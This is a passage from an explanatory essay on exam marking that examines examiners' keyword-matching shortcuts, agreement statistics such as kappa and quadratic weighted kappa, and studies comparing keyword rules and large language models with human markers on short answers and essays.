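The answers gave the prediction mixed support. Few changes were large, though most of those went the expected way. Biology and French examiners reported much less scrutinising after they had finished the early sample of scripts that a senior examiner checks, and biology examiners also reported somewhat more matching and scanning. Mathematics examiners reported less evaluating and scrutinising later on, but also less scanning. Business studies examiners reported no large changes. On two French questions, examiners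 reported less matching as time went on. Overall, examiners in biology, business studies and French still reported evaluating more often than any other strategy.

All of this relies on examiners' memories of their own thinking, collected in January after the marking was over. The groups were also tiny. Only five French examiners replied, so one examiner changing their answer moved the figures by 20 percentage points, enough to count as a "noticeable" difference in the analysis.

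Even a clear shift towards matching would not prove that the marking had got worse. An examiner who has already decided that "cancel out" deserves the mark can recognise it instantly the next time. Marking gets worse when the examiner has learned to recognise the word "balanced" instead of the claim that the forces balance.

### Longer answers

Examiners can rely less on matching when they mark extended answers. Sarah Hack, a former A-level psychology examiner, describes her doctoral research on marking these answers in *Quality of marking* (2019), a journal from AQA, the exam board that sets about half of Britain's GCSEs and A-levels. In one study, 43 people, some of them new to marking, marked answers to four psychology questions. For a short-answer question, 98% of their marks were acceptably close to the principal examiner's, compared with 72% for a 12-mark question beginning "Discuss".

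The markers used all five strategies, but for the long answers they relied mainly on evaluating. They formed an impression of each answer during a careful first reading. Then they usually reread it less closely, comparing it with the mark scheme to decide on a mark.

Hack also surveyed 53 examiners four times during a three-week marking period. They got faster, but their replies did not suggest that they were reading less thoroughly. They saved time by looking at the printed mark scheme less and by re-reading less. This is only partly reassuring, because markers in the earlier study compared the answer with the scheme during the second reading, so an examiner who skips it may be giving more weight to a first impression. But accurate and inaccurate examiners used much the same strategies, and the accurate ones were more likely to have a version of the mark scheme in their heads, so examiners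 who stop looking at the printed scheme may simply know it well.

When six A-level geography examiners thought aloud, most of what they noticed concerned geography or the requirements of the question, which lessens the concern that first impressions could rest on the wrong things. They mentioned language or handwriting 86 times, but only 10 of those remarks contributed to an overall judgement about anything other than the marks reserved for communication. In those 10 cases, the writing was generally unclear enough to obscure the candidate's meaning. Several examiners said they would not lower a script's mark for weak expression.

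People can't report influences they are unaware of, however, and experiments are less reassuring. In their 2005 review of research on marking, Meadows and Billington describe a 1976 experiment in which 45 teachers and 36 student teachers rated paragraphs that varied in both content and handwriting. Neater paragraphs consistently scored higher, whatever their content. In another experiment, student teachers gave average essays lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Meadows and Billington conclude that such biases are less likely when questions have clear right answers and mark schemes are tight, so they are less of a concern for the hailstone question than for a "Discuss" question.

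Elliott found examiners using rules of thumb, some learned at their training meetings. A senior history examiner told the team that an answer which ignored the factor named in the question could not get more than 18 marks. One examiner judged history essays largely by how much "information" they contained. A program that counts keywords could make a fair attempt at applying either rule.

At one English meeting, the principal examiner brought a very short essay, apparently as an example of poor work. The other examiners liked it and pointed out that its tiny handwriting fitted about twice the usual number of words on a line. It ended up in the top band. Elliott observes that the group had not overturned the principle that short essays are weak, because they had established that this one was longer than it looked.

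These shortcuts don't necessarily bias the marks. Elliott found that no single feature decided a mark, and senior examiners often attached warnings to their rules, such as that signposting phrases can make an essay seem better structured than it is. Still, examiners can agree with one another for reasons other than the mark scheme. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers scored a speaking test about as consistently as raters in live language tests, before receiving any training or seeing the scoring criteria. Davis suggests that hearing some example responses may have been enough to produce this consistency.

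### Essay length and the time allowed

The best-known argument that human essay marks reward something superficial comes from Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. It concerns the time candidates have to write, not the time examiners have to mark. Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combined figures from College Board research reports, a study by Milo Beckman and writing tests given at MIT. For each test he looked at the share of the variation in scores that was associated with essay length, which is the square of the correlation between the two.

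| Time to write | Variation in scores shared with length | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | about .63–.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about .45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | about .32 or less |

Perelman also cites a study of untimed psychology essays by first-year undergraduates, where the figure was 1.7%. His explanation is that students given 25 minutes to write about something they have never considered can show little except how much they can write, while essays by students who know the subject or have time to think differ in more than length.

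The pattern is striking, but it comes from comparing different tests, taken by different students and marked by different people. The psychology essays also had a limit of 1,250 words. If a word limit makes everybody write about the same amount, length can't predict marks well, even if the markers prefer long essays. Perelman says that most writing with a set length stays within the required range, so some of the decline in his figures may come from word limits and not from extra time. A fairer test would give similar students the same question and the same word limit, and vary only the time.

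A strong correlation between length and score also doesn't prove that examiners reward length itself, because a student with four good points usually needs more words than a student with one. But a machine trained on the scores can use length to predict them whichever explanation is right. Perelman quotes Attali and Burstein, who admit in their account of the e-rater engine that a program which considered only length could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another. They add that such a system would clearly not be valid.

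According to Perelman, e-rater itself came close to this. The version he examined measured organisation by counting the parts of an essay, such as the introduction, main points and conclusion, and measured development by the average number of words in each part. Multiplying the two gives the total number of words in those parts. Two ETS researchers found that both measures were so closely tied to length that a word count could replace them.

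The same version compared an essay's vocabulary with that of the sample essays that human markers had scored highest. If many top essays on a question used the word "entrepreneurship", using it could raise a new essay's score, even in a sentence that made no sense. The markers may have been rewarding good arguments about business, but the comparison measured only shared vocabulary.

### Speed, fatigue and pay

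There is little evidence that rushed or tired examiners take more shortcuts, although it seems obvious that they would. Glazer and Wolfe's *Understanding and Interpreting Human Scoring* lists rating speed alongside rating quality among the outcomes that researchers study. Studies that treat both as outcomes can show what makes markers fast or accurate without showing whether speed makes them careless.

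Researchers in one experiment sorted raters into slow, medium and fast groups and tried to change their pace by telling some of them how quickly they were expected to score. This instruction made no significant difference. The slow and medium raters worked faster than usual whether or not they were told, perhaps because they knew they were in a study. The result is little evidence of how examiners mark when they have many scripts left and a deadline close.

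*Marking consistency over time*, by Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, found only minor changes in how severe or lenient examiners were relative to each other when marking A-level English scripts from the summer of 2000. Exam board staff and senior examiners have long believed that accuracy falls as the deadline approaches, but the paper gives a good reason to distrust that impression. Supervisors are also short of time near the deadline, so they concentrate on checking the examiners who worry them most and naturally see a lot of bad marking.

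Other findings that Meadows and Billington collected are mixed. In one study of 16 people marking writing over seven days, ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first. A study of GCSE and A-level marking found that neither the number of scripts an examiner was given nor a script's place among them had an important effect. An unpublished 1952 study found that as essay markers tired, their marks became higher and closer together. A 1960 study of undergraduate scripts marked in alphabetical order found slightly more very high and very low grades in the second half of the alphabet, which suggests that marks spread out as marking went on.

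*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (2014) still reported that little was known about how tiredness affects the scoring of constructed responses. Elsewhere, people scoring written answers on an evening shift were slightly less accurate on average than those on a day shift. They may have been tired after a day's work, or the evening shift may have attracted different people.

Most of this research measures severity or overall accuracy, which could miss a drift towards keyword matching. An examiner who starts scanning for keywords might credit ten wrong answers that say "not balanced" and refuse ten right ones that say "cancel out". The average mark would stay the same, but twenty candidates would get the wrong mark. To detect this, researchers would need to plant such answers early and late in an examiner's pile and compare the marks.

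Direct evidence on how pay affects marking is even harder to find. Paying examiners by the script gives them a reason to hurry, but we can only guess whether it makes them less accurate, and by how much.

### When matching is the right way to mark

Matching is a sound way to mark a question when only one answer can earn the mark. The French examiners who answered the questionnaire reported relying overwhelmingly on matching for a question whose correct answer was the letter B, where deeper thought would have wasted time. *Investigating the judgemental marking process* proposes that accuracy depends partly on knowing which strategy to use when, so a good examiner needs to recognise when matching is enough.

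People without subject expertise can mark such questions too. Meadows and Billington describe an A-level chemistry trial which suggested that clerical staff could be a reliable alternative to experienced examiners if the questions were chosen carefully. If a clerk can mark these questions from a list, a program with the same list probably can too.

This defence works only for questions where the listed term is sufficient evidence wherever it appears. A clerk who stopped reading at "melting" would credit "melting = condensaition", as AutoMark mistakenly did. For the hailstone question, the term alone was never sufficient, and if the scheme asked only for "balanced", any false credit would be the scheme's fault, not the examiner's.

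Exam boards have an incentive to write schemes of that kind, because closely defined questions produce more consistent marks. Suto and Greatorex suggest that, where scanning is viable, mark schemes could list the key information to scan for, which would make marking more efficient. This is sensible for a question about who makes decisions at a company, but on a question about why the hailstone falls at a steady speed, it would lead markers to look for a word instead of judging the explanation.

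### How a machine inherits the shortcuts

A model trained on marks from hurried examiners learns their shortcuts when those shortcuts are common enough to form a pattern. Suppose 100 students write that the forces on the hailstone are not balanced, and the model recognises these answers as a group and gives each one its most likely mark. If the examiners wrongly credited 20 of the answers at random, the model will credit none of them, which corrects the examiners' errors. If they wrongly credited 60, it will wrongly credit all 100.

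Agreement with the same examiners would be a poor measure of the model's accuracy. In the first case the model marks every answer correctly but agrees with the examiners on only 80 of the 100. In the second it agrees with them on 60, although it marks every answer wrongly. If the examiners had credited all 100, they would have agreed with the model every time, and both would have been wrong on every answer.

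An LLM that works from a mark scheme need not learn from these marks, but they can still affect how it marks. A developer who keeps rewording the prompt until the model agrees with the examiners may end up reproducing the examiners' habits. A model that correctly gives no credit for "not balanced" would look worse than one that credits it, and the developer might change the prompt so that the model accepts the answer.

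Collecting more carelessly marked answers doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample contains the same shared shortcuts. A smaller set marked slowly would be more useful, with extra contradictory and unusually worded answers added because they are rare in ordinary batches. The markers should also write down why each doubtful answer did or didn't deserve the mark. Slower marking alone would not have settled the Open University tutors' disagreement over whether "equal" was enough for the hailstone mark, because somebody had to decide what the mark was meant to reward.

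## Measuring agreement with human marks

A developer can run a marking system on a batch of answers that experts have marked slowly, with their disagreements settled, and count how often the system gives the same mark. The count is easy to misread because two markers can agree often by chance. If 90% of the candidates deserve the mark, a program that gives it to everybody will agree with the experts 90% of the time.

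### Kappa, QWK and the usual thresholds

Kappa corrects for luck. Butcher and Jordan use the standard formula:

κ = (P(a) − P(e)) / (1 − P(e))

P(a) is the proportion of answers on which the two markers agree. P(e) is the proportion on which they would agree if each awarded marks at their usual rate without looking at the answers. Kappa is 1 when the markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The program that gives everybody the mark gets a kappa of 0, because its P(a) and P(e) are both 0.9.

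On an essay marked out of six, plain kappa counts a difference of one mark as heavily as a difference of four. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the differences, so being three marks out costs nine times as much as being one mark out. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that evaluates scoring engines, gives this formula:

QWK = 2 × Cov(M, H) / (Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean M − mean H)²)

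M is the machine's mark and H is the human's. The covariance on the top line is large when the two marks rise and fall together, and the variances measure how spread out each set of marks is. The last term lowers the result if the machine is harsher or more generous than the human on average. On a one-mark question, QWK and kappa are equal.

In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed thresholds for accepting an automated marker:

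- The QWK or the correlation between machine and human marks should be at least .70.
- The QWK should be less than .10 below the QWK between two human markers.
- The average machine mark should be less than .15 standard deviations from the average human mark.

Developers commonly use these thresholds, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023). The rationale for .70 is that, at this correlation, the machine accounts for about half of the variation in the human marks (.70 squared is .49). That isn't very demanding, since Page's program reached .71 in the 1960s with its comma counts and word lengths.

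State testing programs use the same statistics. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* (2024) includes exact agreement and QWK among its evaluation metrics.

### A keyword marker that passes

Imagine 1,000 answers to a one-mark question, sorted by whether they show understanding and whether they contain the expected terms.

| | Uses the terms | Does not use the terms |
|---|---|---|
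| Shows understanding | 600 | 30 |
| Does not show understanding | 40 | 330 |

A pure keyword marker gives the mark to the 640 answers in the first column. A perfect marker gives it to the 630 answers in the first row. They agree on 930 answers, or 93%. The agreement expected by chance is

P(e) = 0.64 × 0.63 + 0.36 × 0.37 ≈ 0.536

so kappa is (0.93 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about 0.85.

The keyword marker easily passes the .70 threshold. Its average mark is only about .02 standard deviations too high because its 40 false credits and 30 false denials nearly cancel out. It would fail the comparison with human markers only if two humans agreed with each other at about .95 or better. On the hailstone question, the Open University's tutors averaged .83 against the question's author.

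But the marker is wrong on all 70 answers that show either the keywords or the understanding, but not both. We can't use the other 930 to tell whether a marker responds to keywords or to understanding, because both lead to the same mark.

A careless examiner who understands the subject might also make 40 false credits and 30 false denials, scattered at random, and would then have the same kappa as the keyword marker. But the examiner would correctly mark about 64 of the 70 awkward answers, all of which the keyword marker gets wrong. A developer who already has expert marks can make this comparison with little extra work by running a simple keyword list over the batch, picking out the answers it gets wrong and checking how the real system marks them.

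The 70 is also a fact about these particular candidates, and it could grow if they learned that the terms were enough.

A system can pass the usual thresholds and still predict human marks badly. Casabianca and colleagues studied a statistic that compares machine marks with the average mark an answer would get from many human markers. It is 1 if the machine predicts that average perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every answer the mean mark. On one test question, the machine marks had a QWK of .86 and almost the same average as the human marks, but scored only .25 on this statistic. The statistic is a useful extra check, but using it still means taking human opinion as the truth.

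### Seven science questions

Butcher and Jordan's trial remains the best-known evidence that keyword rules can mark as well as people. Students on an introductory science course answered seven short questions, and six tutors and three computer systems marked every answer right or wrong. FreeText Author analysed the grammar of each sentence, while OpenMark and a set of regular expressions matched keywords. Nobody had used these answers to write the software's rules. The table gives the percentage of answers on which each agreed with the question's author, who marked without seeing anyone else's marks.

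| Question | Answers | Tutors' average (range) | FreeText Author | OpenMark | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What velocity tells you that speed does not | 189 | 98.9 (97.4–100) | 99.5 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Forces on the hailstone | 248 | 91.9 (83.9–97.2) | 97.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| How igneous rocks form | 150 | 86.9 (80.7–94.0) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 90.7 |
| Telling intrusive from extrusive rock | 129 | 96.7 (91.5–98.4) | 97.6 | 96.1 | 97.7 |
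| Why intrusive rocks have larger crystals | 92 | 95.1 (92.4–97.8) | 98.9 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Recognising a metamorphic rock | 129 | 90.8 (86.0–97.7) | 97.7 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Recognising a sedimentary rock | 132 | 83.2 (66.7–90.2) | 89.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |

FreeText Author beat the tutors' average on all seven questions, and OpenMark beat it on five. When Butcher and Jordan ranked the markers by kappa across all the questions, only one tutor did as well as the software. OpenMark's kappa ranged from .76 on the last two questions to .98 on the first. The tutors averaged .67 on the sedimentary rock question, and one of them scored only .35.

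The comparison favours the software. The author whose marks served as the standard had also developed FreeText Author's rules, and the student who wrote the keyword rules tuned them to reproduce her marks on other answers. The tutors worked only from written guidelines. When they split three against three over "The forces are equal", the software's rules already reflected her decision. She was often in doubt herself, and usually found that she had marked large batches inconsistently.

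Still, some of the tutors' errors were clear mistakes rather than matters of opinion. One tutor gave the mark for "Through cooling of molten rock" but refused it for "When molten rock is cooled". In the Open University's *Short-answer questions*, Jordan recalls a marker in the trial who read "distance" as "direction".

### Why tuned keyword rules did so well

The choice of questions helped the automated marks agree with the human ones. Velocity tells you the direction of motion, so a student who writes "direction" has given nearly the whole answer. The course advised students to write a sentence of no more than 20 words, which left little room to use a correct term in a wrong explanation. For a question like that, nearly all the answers fall into the groups of 600 and 330 in the invented example. Butcher and Jordan say that the main skill in writing free-text questions is knowing which questions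 to ask.

The student programmer also had between 129 and 317 real answers to each question to work from. Working through more answers helped most where his rules had been weakest. OpenMark's agreement with human marks rose to 98.6% on metamorphic rocks and 98.7% on sedimentary rocks. Those figures are inflated, because he had already seen about two-thirds of the answers in the new test.

Consistency also matters a great deal. A rule that accepts "molten rock" accepts it every time, and much of the tutors' disadvantage came from disagreeing with one another or with their own earlier marks. The sophisticated grammar in FreeText Author added less than expected. Butcher and Jordan call it a "huge surprise" that an undergraduate using a simple keyword system could roughly match FreeText Author.

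The remaining difficulty was with answers that add an error to a correct statement, like the one about a balanced force "with more downward force". Any program is likely to match the correct part and miss the error. A question's author can write a rule to refuse a particular answer after seeing it, but can't foresee every error. A human can spot the contradiction, but the question's author "agonised" over such cases, and Butcher and Jordan expect that several humans would disagree about how to mark them. They suggest giving part marks, passing these answers to a person or asking the student to rephrase.

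Such answers barely affect an overall percentage. OpenMark's 98.8% agreement on the hailstone question means it disagreed with the author on three of 248 answers. If only five students had contradicted themselves and the program had wrongly credited three of them, it would have failed on most of the answers that really tested it, and its agreement would still have been 98.8%.

### Language models on harder answers

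Keyword matching did much worse on the 996 school science answers that Zhao and Li used. Their main statistic was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. Unlike kappa, AUC doesn't depend on the pass mark.

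The four hailstone answers show how the AUC is calculated. Jaccard overlap gives the two good answers scores of 1 and 0, and the two bad ones 0.75 and 1. When each good answer is paired with each bad one, the good answer scores higher in one pair, ties in one and scores lower in two. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 1.5 out of 4, or 0.375. This is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5, but these answers were invented to be difficult. The results for the real answers were as follows.

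| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Answer length | .585 |
| TF-IDF similarity | .710 |
| Jaccard keyword overlap | .741 |
| Length and overlap measures combined | .756 |
| Qianwen | .872 |
| DeepSeek | .900 |
| GPT | .909 |

Keyword overlap therefore ranked the correct answer higher in about 74 pairs out of 100, and the LLMs did so in 87 to 91. The overlap method had only one reference answer for each question and no hand-written rules, so the result does not show how well a carefully tuned system like OpenMark would have done.

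The low marks for contradictory answers are the strongest sign that the models did more than count words. On the scale from 0 to 4, answers labelled contradictory in the dataset averaged 1.48 from GPT, 1.10 from DeepSeek and 1.22 from Qianwen, while correct answers averaged between 2.9 and 3.2. Contradictory answers even scored slightly lower than irrelevant ones, which would be strange if the models mainly rewarded vocabulary. These are averages, however, so some contradictory answers may have scored well.

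The LLMs were still far from reliable. Zhao and Li's error counts imply that about 250 of the 996 answers were officially correct, so a program that rejected every answer would have been right 75% of the time. With a pass mark of 3, GPT was right 84.5% of the time and had a kappa of .59. It credited 77 wrong answers and rejected 77 correct ones, so almost a third of the answers it credited were wrong. Qianwen was stricter, crediting 44 wrong answers and rejecting 125 correct ones.

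By the .70 threshold, all three LLMs fail and the invented keyword marker passes. The keyword marker also has a higher AUC, at about .92. But the invented students nearly always used the terms when they understood and avoided them when they didn't. Real students are less consistent, so these results don't show that keyword lists are better than LLMs. An agreement figure describes a marker on a particular set of answers, and comparing figures from different sets can be badly misleading.

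Zhao and Li collected no new human marks and relied on the labels that came with the dataset, which dates from 2013. All three models disagreed with the label on the same 89 answers. The models may have made the same mistake, or some of the labels may be wrong. Science teachers would have to review the answers to find out. The dataset's age is another reason for caution, since the models' training data might have included some of the answers and labels.

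### Where agreement breaks down

Butcher and Jordan suspected that agreement would fall once markers could give part marks. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) found that it did. In the study, Israeli high-school students answered questions about how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. A biology education expert checked each answer for ten points. A second expert and several AI systems then did the same for 152 answers to each question.

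The second expert disagreed with the first on an average of 0.2 points out of ten for smoking and 0.3 for anaemia. GPT-5.2, working from instructions and ten marked examples per point, disagreed on 1.7 and 1.4. It was almost perfect on answers that contained all ten points, but disagreed with the first expert on nearly three points when answers contained six. A smaller language model trained on 669 marked answers did better on answers in the middle of the range, though it still disagreed with the first expert more than the second expert did.

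Students who half understand an explanation often know most of its words, so one would expect partly correct answers to show a gap between vocabulary and understanding. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues do not report whether the models gave these students too much or too little credit, so the pattern is consistent with the worry that the models reward keywords rather than understanding, but does not confirm it. The same system would also look much better on a batch with many perfect and very poor answers than on a batch of middling ones.

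Agreement with human markers also depends on the question. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from eight studies. Each result was a QWK for one language model, in one configuration, on one of ten short-answer questions from American schools, five on science and five on reading. The models agreed with human markers less well on the reading questions, which Hardy argues depend more on meaning and less on particular words. How well the human markers agreed with each other on a question did not predict how well the models would do.

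On one reading question, students had to name a character trait of a girl called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Two humans agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of .97. The best specially trained system reached .73 and GPT-4 reached .50. When Hardy tried the methods from the studies, the models often accepted "frustrated" or "caring for her sister" as traits, though one is a passing emotion and the other is something Rose does. The models were giving credit for wording that resembled a trait without checking that it named one, though this isn't keyword matching in the strict sense, since no list contained those words.

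Hardy warns that readers should trust only the direction of the effects, not their size. The newest GPT models in the data are GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, so the results provide little evidence of how well current models mark. Hardy also found that GPT-style models did worse than an older type of model, but all the older models had been trained on marked answers, while many of the GPT-style ones had only been given a prompt. The difference in performance may therefore be due as much to training as to design.

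A bigger worry is that 65 of the 75 studies that tested pretrained language models on these questions left out QWK or some of the ten questions. Hardy thinks researchers were hiding bad results. If so, published agreement figures are too high, and readers should see the results for each question before accepting an average.

The format of the assessment can make an even larger difference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five LLMs with human markers on structured questions and essays, and three of those models on scientific plots. They measured how closely the models' ranking of the work matched the humans' using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

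| Type of work | Rank correlation between LLMs and humans |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, without the official solution | .72 to .85 |
| The same questions, with the official solution | .82 to .89 |
| University exam questions, without the official solution | .61 to .69 |
| Scientific plots | .84 to .91 |
| Essays, under three kinds of instruction | −.10 to .15 |

The researchers used structured answers generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they couldn't get suitable student work. The good results on those questions are therefore weaker evidence about marking real candidates' answers than they seem.

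Giving the models the official solution reduced undeserved full marks but not undeserved zeros. Without it, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers whose human reference mark was zero, typically ones with a plausible but wrong number. With it, they did so for only two. But the number of fully correct answers that all five models marked zero rose from 9 to 12. On one question, whose official answer was 9.4 yards, they rejected an exact calculation of 9.361. A reference answer can apparently make a capable model more literal, the same problem keyword lists have with "cancel out".

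The human markers hardly agreed on which essays were better. Their average correlation with one another was only .05, so there was almost no shared ranking for the LLMs to reproduce. The study therefore can't show whether the LLMs judged the essays well or badly, even though their results look like a failure.

It does show how misleading closeness to human marks can be. With guidance but no marked examples, the models' combined mark was on average about 13 marks out of 100 away from the average human mark. After the models saw five marked scripts, the gap fell to about 3, while two human markers typically differed by about 7. But the models still could not reproduce even the weak human ordering, so the smaller gap does not mean they had become better markers than people. They had learned roughly what marks the humans tended to give, and a program that gave every script the average mark would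 also have come close.

### The claim that software marks essays as well as people

The most famous claim of human-level essay marking is based on agreement statistics. In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner presented a comparison of nine essay-marking engines, eight of them from commercial vendors by most accounts. The comparison used eight sets of essays from six American states, about 22,000 essays in all, of which 4,343 were used for the final test. Shermis and Hamner concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to those of human markers. Shermis's university claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release, and newspapers repeated the claim.

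Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the study's data do not support its conclusion. His main objection is that the study measured people and machines against different scores. It compared each human with the other human, but each engine with a final score derived from both. In four of the eight sets, the final score was the higher of the two human scores. Perelman gives the example of an essay that deserves 3.4. Two humans who must give whole marks might reasonably choose 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and in three of those four cases the final score is 4. An engine can learn to round up, but the humans don't know that they should.

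The table compares the two human readers with the median engine. The second set appears twice because its essays received one score for content and style and another for grammar and spelling.

| Essay set | Final score | QWK, two humans | QWK, median engine | Exact agreement, two humans | Exact agreement, median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both scores combined | .73 | .78 | 64% | 44% |
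| 2, content and style | First human's score | .80 | .70 | 76% | 68% |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First human's score | .76 | .66 | 73% | 66% |
| 3 | Higher score | .77 | .72 | 72% | 69% |
| 4 | Higher score | .85 | .76 | 76% | 65% |
| 5 | Higher score | .74 | .81 | 59% | 68% |
| 6 | Higher score | .74 | .76 | 63% | 64% |
| 7 | Both scores combined | .72 | .77 | 28% | 12% |
| 8 | Both scores combined | .61 | .68 | 29% | 16% |

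The median engine has a higher QWK than the humans in five of the nine rows, but the humans have higher exact agreement in seven. Neither count is a fair comparison, because combining two humans' scores has two opposite effects. It cancels out some of their individual errors, so the engines are compared with a more reliable score than the humans are, since each human is compared with only one other. This raises the engines' QWK on sets 1, 7 and 8. But combined scores also have more possible values. On set 1, each human chose from six possible scores while the engines had to choose from eleven, so the engines were bound to match exactly less often.

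Perelman's objection to taking the higher score is sound, but it can't explain all the results. The engines had a higher QWK than the humans on five sets, three of which didn't use that rule, and the humans had a higher QWK on two sets that did.

Only the second set compared humans and engines against the same score, because the first reader's score was the final score. The second reader's QWK for content and style was .80, while the nine engines ranged from .62 to .74. The second reader also did better than every engine on grammar and spelling. This is the fairest comparison in the study, but it covers only one essay question.

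Perelman also complains that the study reported no tests of statistical significance, even though nine engines had many chances to beat the humans by luck. He asked Shermis and Hamner to retract the study or answer him in print. The only response he records is Shermis's remark to the press in 2013 that he had run no such tests because major vendors of the software, including Pearson and McGraw-Hill, had made that a condition. This explains the omission but doesn't answer the objection about different targets. Shermis and Hamner also published a version of the study as a book chapter that year.

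Perelman also questioned what the scores meant. Four of the eight sets tested whether students had understood a text, not how well they wrote. In the sixth set, students described the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed eight, including flammable gases, violent winds and laws against flying low. Perelman had taken only one programming class, in 1967, but was fairly confident that he could write a program to score such answers well by counting key phrases and their synonyms. He doesn't report trying it. A keyword baseline like Zhao and Li's would have been easy to add. If it had also reached a QWK of about .76, the engines' success on that set would have been no evidence that they did more than count key phrases.

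## Comparing scores with other evidence of understanding

If a program that counts key phrases matched the human marks on the airship question, the human markers might have been counting phrases too. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same students' understanding in a way that doesn't depend on marking those answers.

Testing specialists look for convergent evidence, meaning that scores rise and fall with other measures of the same understanding, and discriminant evidence, meaning that scores correlate less strongly with measures of something else, such as vocabulary or fluency. Suppose two markers score the same students' answers to a set of questions like the hailstone one. The students are also interviewed about forces, solve some new problems (the lift rising at a steady speed, for example) and take a test of physics vocabulary. The invented correlations below show a good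 result and a bad one.

| Other measure | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about forces | .65 | .45 |
| New problems | .60 | .40 |
| Physics vocabulary test | .35 | .70 |
| Length of answers | .10 | .50 |

Anyone who saw only the interview row might accept Marker B, since .45 is a respectable correlation in educational research. But students who understand forces usually know the words as well, so a marker that responds only to words will still correlate with the interview. A partial correlation estimates how closely the marks go with the interview among students whose vocabulary is equally good:

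(r(mark, interview) − r(mark, vocabulary) × r(interview, vocabulary)) / √((1 − r(mark, vocabulary)²) × (1 − r(interview, vocabulary)²))

If interview and vocabulary scores correlate at .40, controlling for vocabulary lowers Marker A's correlation with interview scores only from .65 to .59, but lowers Marker B's from .45 to .26. Marker A's correlation of .35 with vocabulary is not a concern, because the interview scores correlate with vocabulary slightly more strongly.

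Random errors in either measure pull a correlation towards zero, so a low correlation may only mean that the interview was too short or the marking was inconsistent. This makes weak convergent evidence hard to interpret and can make discriminant evidence look stronger than it is.

Agreement between automated scores and other evidence of understanding can be modest. In *Supporting comprehension*, researchers scored essays by hand for five correct causal ideas from a text. A program also measured each essay's overlap in meaning with a model answer, using an older method based on which words tend to occur together. The two scores correlated at .44, so they shared about a fifth of their variation. The researchers offered this as support for their hand scoring, but it also suggests that overlap with a model answer would have been a poor substitute for looking for the ideas.

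### Interviews about natural selection

Some of the most useful evidence comes from biology students explaining evolution. In natural selection, individuals vary, and inherited variations that help them survive and reproduce become more common. Many students believe instead that animals change because they need to. Students can use the words "adapt", "mutation" and "survive" in either explanation.

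Nehm and Schonfeld (2008), in *Measuring Knowledge of Natural Selection*, compared three ways of measuring what biology majors at an American university understood. In one class, 100 students took a 20-question multiple-choice test and answered five open questions, such as how cheetahs came to run so fast. The researchers counted how many of seven key concepts each student used in the written answers and, separately, how many misconceptions appeared. They also interviewed 18 volunteers for about 25 minutes each.

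On average these students used 3.8 of the seven concepts, but only 14% expressed no misconceptions. In a second class of 82, the figures were 4.3 concepts and 30%. A mark scheme that listed only creditable points would therefore have given reasonable marks to many students who also held wrong ideas. One student wrote that fast cheetahs positioned their legs in a certain way until "it became an environmentally controlled mutation". The answer also mentions generations and survival, so keyword matching would give it credit. The researchers found that it expressed the belief that animals pass on characteristics acquired during their lives.

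To take account of such beliefs, Nehm and Schonfeld used a combined score based on two fractions:

(key concepts / (key concepts + misconceptions)) × (key concepts / 7)

A student who gives four correct concepts and no misconceptions gets 4/4 × 4/7, or about .57. A student who gives four correct concepts and two misconceptions gets 4/6 × 4/7, or .38. (The actual score uses exponents to put the results on a scale like that of ordinary grades.) A program that only looks for correct concepts would give both students the same score.

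For discriminant evidence, the 18 interviewed students also took a ten-question test about rocks. If scores on the evolution tests had correlated significantly with scores on the rock test, Nehm and Schonfeld would have suspected that the evolution tests measured something more general, such as skill at taking tests. The idea was sensible, but with 18 students a correlation must reach about .47 to be statistically significant, so a worrying correlation of .40 would usually go unnoticed. A test about rocks also can't identify students who have learned the language of evolution without the ideas. A test of evolutionary vocabulary would have addressed that problem more directly.

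*Assessing Scientific Practices Using Machine-Learning Methods* (Beggrow, Ha and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar comparison that included computer scoring. All 104 undergraduates gave an interview, wrote explanations of evolutionary change and took a multiple-choice test. The interview scores correlated at .63 with the computer's scores for the written explanations and at .35 with the multiple-choice scores, which corresponds to about 40% and 12% shared variation. The program also identified correct and naive ideas as accurately as human scorers did.

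This is strong evidence that automated marks for written answers can track understanding. But interviews and written answers both require students to explain things in words, so fluent students may have an advantage in both that they lack in a multiple-choice test. Students can also recite a memorised phrase as easily as they can write it, so an interview is a better test of understanding only if the interviewer asks what the phrase means.

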